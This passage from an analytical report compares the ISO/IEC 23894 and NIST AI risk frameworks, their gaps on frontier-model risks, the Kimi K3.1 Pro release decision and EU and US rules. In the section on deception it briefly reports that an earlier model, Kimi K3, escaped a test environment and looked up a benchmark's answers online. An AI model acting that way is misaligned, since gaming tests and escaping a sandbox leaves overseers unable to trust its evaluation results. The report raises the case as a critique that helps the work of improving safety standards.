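| Analysis | Assess consequences and likelihood (6.4.3) | Estimate likelihood and magnitude (Map 5.1); test for fairness and bias (Measure 2.11) |
| Decision | Compare the nine-point gap with the three-point limit (6.4.4) | Decide whether to proceed (Manage 1.1) and what to fix first (Manage 1.2) |
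| Response | Choose a treatment, such as retraining the model, and plan it (6.5) | Plan the response (Manage 1.3); document the remaining risk (Manage 1.4) |
| Follow-up | Monitor, review and record (6.6, 6.7) | Monitor the model in use (Manage 4.1) |

The steps are largely the same, but the RMF is more specific about testing and applicants. A lender following the RMF would document its test data and metrics, involve assessors who did not build the model, and give applicants a way to report problems and appeal decisions. ISO/IEC 23894 has no clause devoted to appeals, although a lender could offer them as a risk treatment.

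ISO/IEC 23894 is more specific about the lender itself. The lender would list and value its assets, a step the RMF lacks. It would also consider whether a model that keeps learning could cause it to break its contracts, and whether its loan officers might lose the skill to judge applications themselves, which matters if they are meant to review the refusals.

Both frameworks leave the hardest choices to the lender. Neither sets the three-point limit or specifies whether wrongful refusals are the right thing to compare. The lender could instead compare each group's approval rate, and a model that does well on one measure can do badly on the other. 23894 suggests that stakeholders help define fairness, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

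The test is also flawed because the lender knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, so the data leave out applicants it refused. NIST warns in an appendix that the correct answers needed to check an AI system may not exist or may be unavailable, but it offers no remedy there.

Lenders can choose whether to follow ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST framework, but they must answer to their regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has a framework for examining how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. That framework, OCC (2026), covers testing, human control and risk from outside suppliers, among other subjects.

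### Whether either document shaped the other

The crosswalks show only that the two documents are compatible. They are not evidence that NIST shaped 23894, because anyone can draw up a crosswalk between texts written separately. NIST also states that listing a crosswalk does not imply that it endorses the other document or that the two fully overlap.

The dates are evidence against a large NIST role in shaping 23894. SC 42 discussed Germany's proposal on risk assessment in October 2018, more than two years before Congress gave NIST its mandate. NIST released its first draft of the RMF in March 2022 and its second that August. The final draft of 23894 already existed when NIST published the final RMF in January 2023. American experts could have brought ideas from NIST's drafts into SC 42 during 2022, and NIST presented its work at the committee's workshop that year. But those ideas would have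 arrived late in the drafting, and no public document shows a passage that changed as a result.

The text of 23894 doesn't suggest it either. Its structure comes from ISO 31000, and its three normative references (the documents needed to apply it) are ISO 31000, ISO Guide 73 and 22989.

The case that 23894 influenced the RMF is slightly stronger. NIST had the final draft of 23894 when it released the RMF, and it clearly borrowed from other ISO texts. But it organised the RMF around a core set of functions, as in its earlier frameworks, rather than around the ISO process. Shared sources are enough to explain the similarities. The US advisory group reached much the same view of the RMF and two other SC 42 standards, 5338 and 5339, which it describes in a crosswalk on NIST's website as "developed independently with some shared foundations" in 22989.

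The documented borrowing is by NIST from ISO. In 2024 NIST said it was also encouraging international standards bodies to incorporate the RMF, but by then ISO/IEC 23894 had been out for more than a year.

### The revision of the NIST framework

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the RMF. Slides by NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as upcoming work in March 2026, and in August a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* of the RMF still described the new version as in progress. NIST has since begun replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications, under an executive order of 29 September 2026, but the framework had kept its name on the agency's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September. Version 1.0 therefore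 still appears to be current in late 2026.

The instruction may change the framework less than it seems to. Version 1.0 does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change". It does mention diversity, equity and inclusion, most prominently in a category on the workforce under the Govern function. NIST could delete that category without changing the crosswalk, because the crosswalk maps whole functions.

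A broader edit would matter more. If NIST also removed the subcategory on environmental impact, the matching objective in Annex A of 23894 would lose its clearest counterpart. Removing the subcategory on fairness and bias would remove the central test in the lender's assessment, though the Action Plan's list does not mention bias. If NIST reorganised the four functions, the advisory group would have to redo the crosswalk. The version number should show early on how large the revision is, since NIST's policy is to call a minor revision 1.1 and to change the first digit only for a major one.

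## Whether the standards cover the risks of frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. ISO/IEC 23894 gives developers of these models a sensible order of work, but almost no help in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 supply only vocabulary for that decision.

Critics say the standards name no tests for dangerous capabilities, set no thresholds at which a developer should stop, overlook models that behave deceptively, and neglect harm to people outside the organisation. The complaints about tests and deception are well founded. The standards do address the question of when to stop and the risk of harm to outsiders, but only in general terms.

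### What is absent and what is only general

ANSI lists eleven objectives and seven risk sources from the annexes of 23894. None of them refers to a model's ability to help somebody break into a network or make a pathogen. A developer could deal with such abilities under "safety" or "security", but only if it already knew to look for them.

SC 42's work on measurement has a similar gap. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2024), a committee draft, lists measures for twelve common machine-learning tasks, such as accuracy for classification. These measures show how well a system does what its developer wants, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures how well it can do things the developer does not want it to do. The draft acknowledges that existing metrics concentrate on whether a system performs its function and neglect reliability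 and security.

Deception is missing from the eight aspects of trustworthiness in 22989 and from the objectives and risk sources in 23894. This matters because a test score is useful only if the model took the test honestly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Kimi K3, escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. ISO/IEC 22989 tells developers to keep test data separate from training data, which guards against a developer's mistakes but not against a model that fetches the answers during the test. The draft amendment to 22989 has two sentences on alignment, and neither gives a method for checking it.

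Under 23894, an organisation sets its risk criteria before it assesses a risk, and it can choose to treat the risk by abandoning the project. A developer that follows the guidance will therefore have a stopping point, but it can set that point at any level of risk.

Harm to outsiders is the least clear of the four. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on risk management* (2023) advises considering stakeholders and the environment, but it gives the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value" and describes the new risks of AI as risks "for an organization". If an attacker used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer could count only the damage to its own reputation and still claim, with some justification, to have followed the guidance.

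SC 42 has since done more about this in ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) describes it as helping organisations assess how an AI system and its foreseeable applications could affect individuals, groups and society. It is a separate document, and it too is only guidance.

### A test case: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify it. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the later phase of training that turns a general model into a useful assistant or agent.

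The extra training also made the model better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It passes if it can make the program run code the model has chosen within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

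If Moonshot had applied 23894 to its release decision, it would first have defined the scope and context, including that nobody can recall an open model. Next it would have set its risk criteria (clause 6.3.4). It would have listed its assets, the sources of risk, possible events such as a criminal using the model to attack a hospital, and its existing controls, chiefly the data cuts. It would then have assessed consequences and likelihood. The 81% would have helped only partly, because it is evidence of what the model can do when someone asks, but little evidence of how many people will ask or how much damage the model would let them do that they couldn't do already.

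Under clause 6.4.4, Moonshot would compare the results with its own criteria, so the answer would depend on those criteria.

| Possible criterion | Result for the released model |
|---|---|
| No better at hacking than the best closed models | Acceptable, by Moonshot's account |
| No better than DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash (85.7% on Moonshot's test) | Acceptable, though the version without the cuts would fail |
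| No better than Moonshot's previous open model (33.3%) | Unacceptable |
| Solves no more than half of the tasks | Unacceptable |

A company could adopt any of these and still be following 23894. The standard doesn't specify whether 81% is acceptable, or even whether a hacking test score is the right criterion.

Moonshot did have its own criterion, similar to the first in the table. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot argued that the model still lagged behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

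Defenders do benefit, but the criterion is weak. It lets the acceptable level rise whenever a closed competitor improves. It also treats equal capability as equal risk, although the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, cut off an attacker and update the safeguards. Moonshot loses most of that control once people have downloaded the weights. It can still learn of a problem through the monitoring and review described in 23894 (6.6), but it can no longer apply the usual treatments.

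The standard would still have been useful in one respect, since its guidance is to set criteria first. It isn't clear whether Moonshot chose its release principle before or after it saw the scores, and a dated record of the decision would make the principle more convincing.

### What European assessors found

The most detailed official criticism of 23894 comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service. Its researchers compared international standards with the requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Under the Act, once the Commission has accepted a harmonised standard and published its reference, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements.

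Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, found that the international standards under consideration covered the Act's requirements in part, and that Europe already had plans to fill many of the gaps. The verdict on 23894 had become sharper by May 2024, when Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC shared a presentation with a Commission official, Evas (2024), in *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*. Soler Garrido listed four problems with 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001:

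- Their aims and terms differ from the Act's, starting with the definition of risk.
- They concentrate on the organisation and pay limited attention to the product.
- They consist mostly of guidance, with few requirements.
- They leave technical gaps against several of the Act's requirements.

The disagreement stems from how risk is defined. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, while 23894 defines it in relation to an organisation's objectives. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* argues that protecting those objectives is fundamentally different from protecting individuals. It adds that international standards do not address many modern systems, such as those built on generative AI, and that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. The last point rules out 23894, which offers only guidance,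 however good that guidance is.

The JRC measured the standards against rules for high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or medical devices, and did not examine whether 23894 could handle a model that writes exploits. Its complaint about organisational focus also applies to frontier models, but its complaint about legal form does not, because a frontier developer outside Europe may not care about presumptions of conformity.

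The European standards committee decided to write its own risk standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the committee declined to develop it jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context". The proposal for the standard, which the British standards body BSI hosts on its website, called for comparing 23894 and 42001 with the Act's article on risk management and writing a new text to fill the gaps.

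The result is a draft called prEN 18228. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is not meant for risks to organisations, which is nearly the reverse of 23894's scope. It also *requires* providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained that the Act uses open terms, such as "effective" human oversight and "appropriate" data, and relies on standards to turn them into concrete steps. But the draft standard, too, gives no number and leaves the central judgement to the provider. The JRC accepts that one standard can't prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants clear rules on how providers choose their tests and thresholds, and on the evidence they must produce. ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't meet this more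 modest demand either.

### Whether more specific documents fill the gap

One defence of ISO/IEC 23894 is that it is meant to be general. Under its scope clause, any organisation can customise the guidance. The same text has to serve a bank, a hospital and the AI developer Moonshot, so the detail has to come from elsewhere.

Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have supplied some of that detail in a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models, first published in 2023 and updated in 2025. They took the outcomes in the NIST AI RMF one at a time and added advice for developers of the largest models, also drawing on 23894. They ask developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, to have people attack the model to find weaknesses, and to consider whether it could contribute to a catastrophe. Their profile is a criticism of the general documents,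 but it is also evidence that better guidance can be built on them.

NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 names twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons and easier cyberattacks. It suggests that organisations plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. NIST has also drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful foundation models. The guidance, which reached its second draft in January 2025, advises developers to estimate how much a model could help people do serious harm before they release it.

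These documents would have made the question much more specific in Kimi's case. Moonshot would have known to test for hacking ability and to consider what an attacker could do with the weights. It could not have used them to decide whether 81% was too high, because they too leave the acceptable level to the developer. They are also voluntary, and NIST wrote its documents to accompany its own framework, so a company that reads only 23894 will not find them there. The defence correctly describes how standards are meant to work but overstates what 23894 gives its users.

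A better defence is that an early threshold could lock in a bad measure. SC 42's own benchmarking draft supports this, warning that developers can over-fit models to popular tests and that benchmarks usually cover narrow tasks. Kimi's score, for example, rose from 33.3% to 81% between two models built on the same base. If a committee had used K3's results to fix a limit, the test would soon have become much easier, and by the time the standard appeared it might no longer have separated safe models from dangerous ones.

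This is a good reason not to put a number in an international standard, but it doesn't justify leaving out everything else. SC 42 could set rules that would still apply if the benchmarks changed. It could tell developers to test for named dangerous capabilities, to fix and publish the criteria before the results are in, to repeat the tests after each major round of training, and to let outsiders check the work.

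Defenders also point out, correctly, that consensus takes years. The JRC reports that even Europe's committee moved more slowly than its participants expected, although a law depended on its standards. A text that dozens of countries have accepted is also harder to dismiss as one company's or one government's preference. But while the time needed for consensus explains the gap in the standards' coverage of frontier model risks, the gap remains.

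### The committee's pace and the technology's

SC 42's 2025 plan lists new projects on addressing risks in generative AI and on reporting AI incidents, along with a series of standards on testing. The United States has opposed some new work on generative AI, including a project on the quality of its output.

The group responsible for testing expects a standard within about three years for testing machine-learning systems that do not keep learning, and in five years or more for systems that do. The group that handles computational approaches lists a "potential AGI related topic" under five years or more, which means 2030 at the earliest.

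That entry is weak evidence of what SC 42 as a whole thinks. The plan's roadmaps are only examples, and none comes from the trustworthiness group, where work on dangerous capabilities would best fit. The computational group might also be thinking about technical methods rather than safety. Still, the plan does not suggest that the committee expects to need rules for much more powerful systems soon.

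Other people do expect such systems soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed down. In a debate the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. If the AI Futures Project is right, SC 42 will take up its AGI topic at least two years too late. Erdil's estimate would leave time for two or three generations of standards, but they would still come too late for Kimi, which is already out.

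ISO/IEC 23894 took about 52 months from the first recorded discussion to publication. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, they would double between seven and thirteen times before a standard that took as long today was published.

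### Where governments and companies are writing frontier rules

In Europe, a code of practice published in July 2025 covers the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's request for harmonised standards leaves those duties out, so the draft standard prEN 18228 will not settle what a frontier developer must do about the model itself. The code's safety chapter deals with offensive hacking, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It asks developers to define levels of risk in advance and not to proceed if a model exceeds the level they defined as acceptable.

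That is much closer to the Kimi decision than anything in 23894, although the developer again proposes the levels. The main difference is that a regulator can examine the developer's choice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes codes and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. Tanner and colleagues report that Europe has postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. The first of them will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, which takes some pressure off the standards committee.

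It is unclear whether the code draws on 22989, 23053 or 23894. Under both the code and 23894, organisations should identify risks, analyse them and compare them with criteria set beforehand, but most risk management includes these steps.

The United States has turned to voluntary arrangements with a few companies. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models" and a framework that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has its own testing agreements with five developers, and it is not clear how these relate to the framework in the order.

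The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September, with six leading companies taking part. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. The companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report of 3 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

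That deadline leaves about eight weeks, roughly as long as SC 42's shorter ballots on whether to start a project. It is also unclear whether the accord draws on the three ISO standards. The auditors will need criteria to audit against, and ISO/IEC 42001 would suit them better than 23894. But 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so an auditor could confirm that Moonshot had a process for deciding on Kimi without assessing the 81%.
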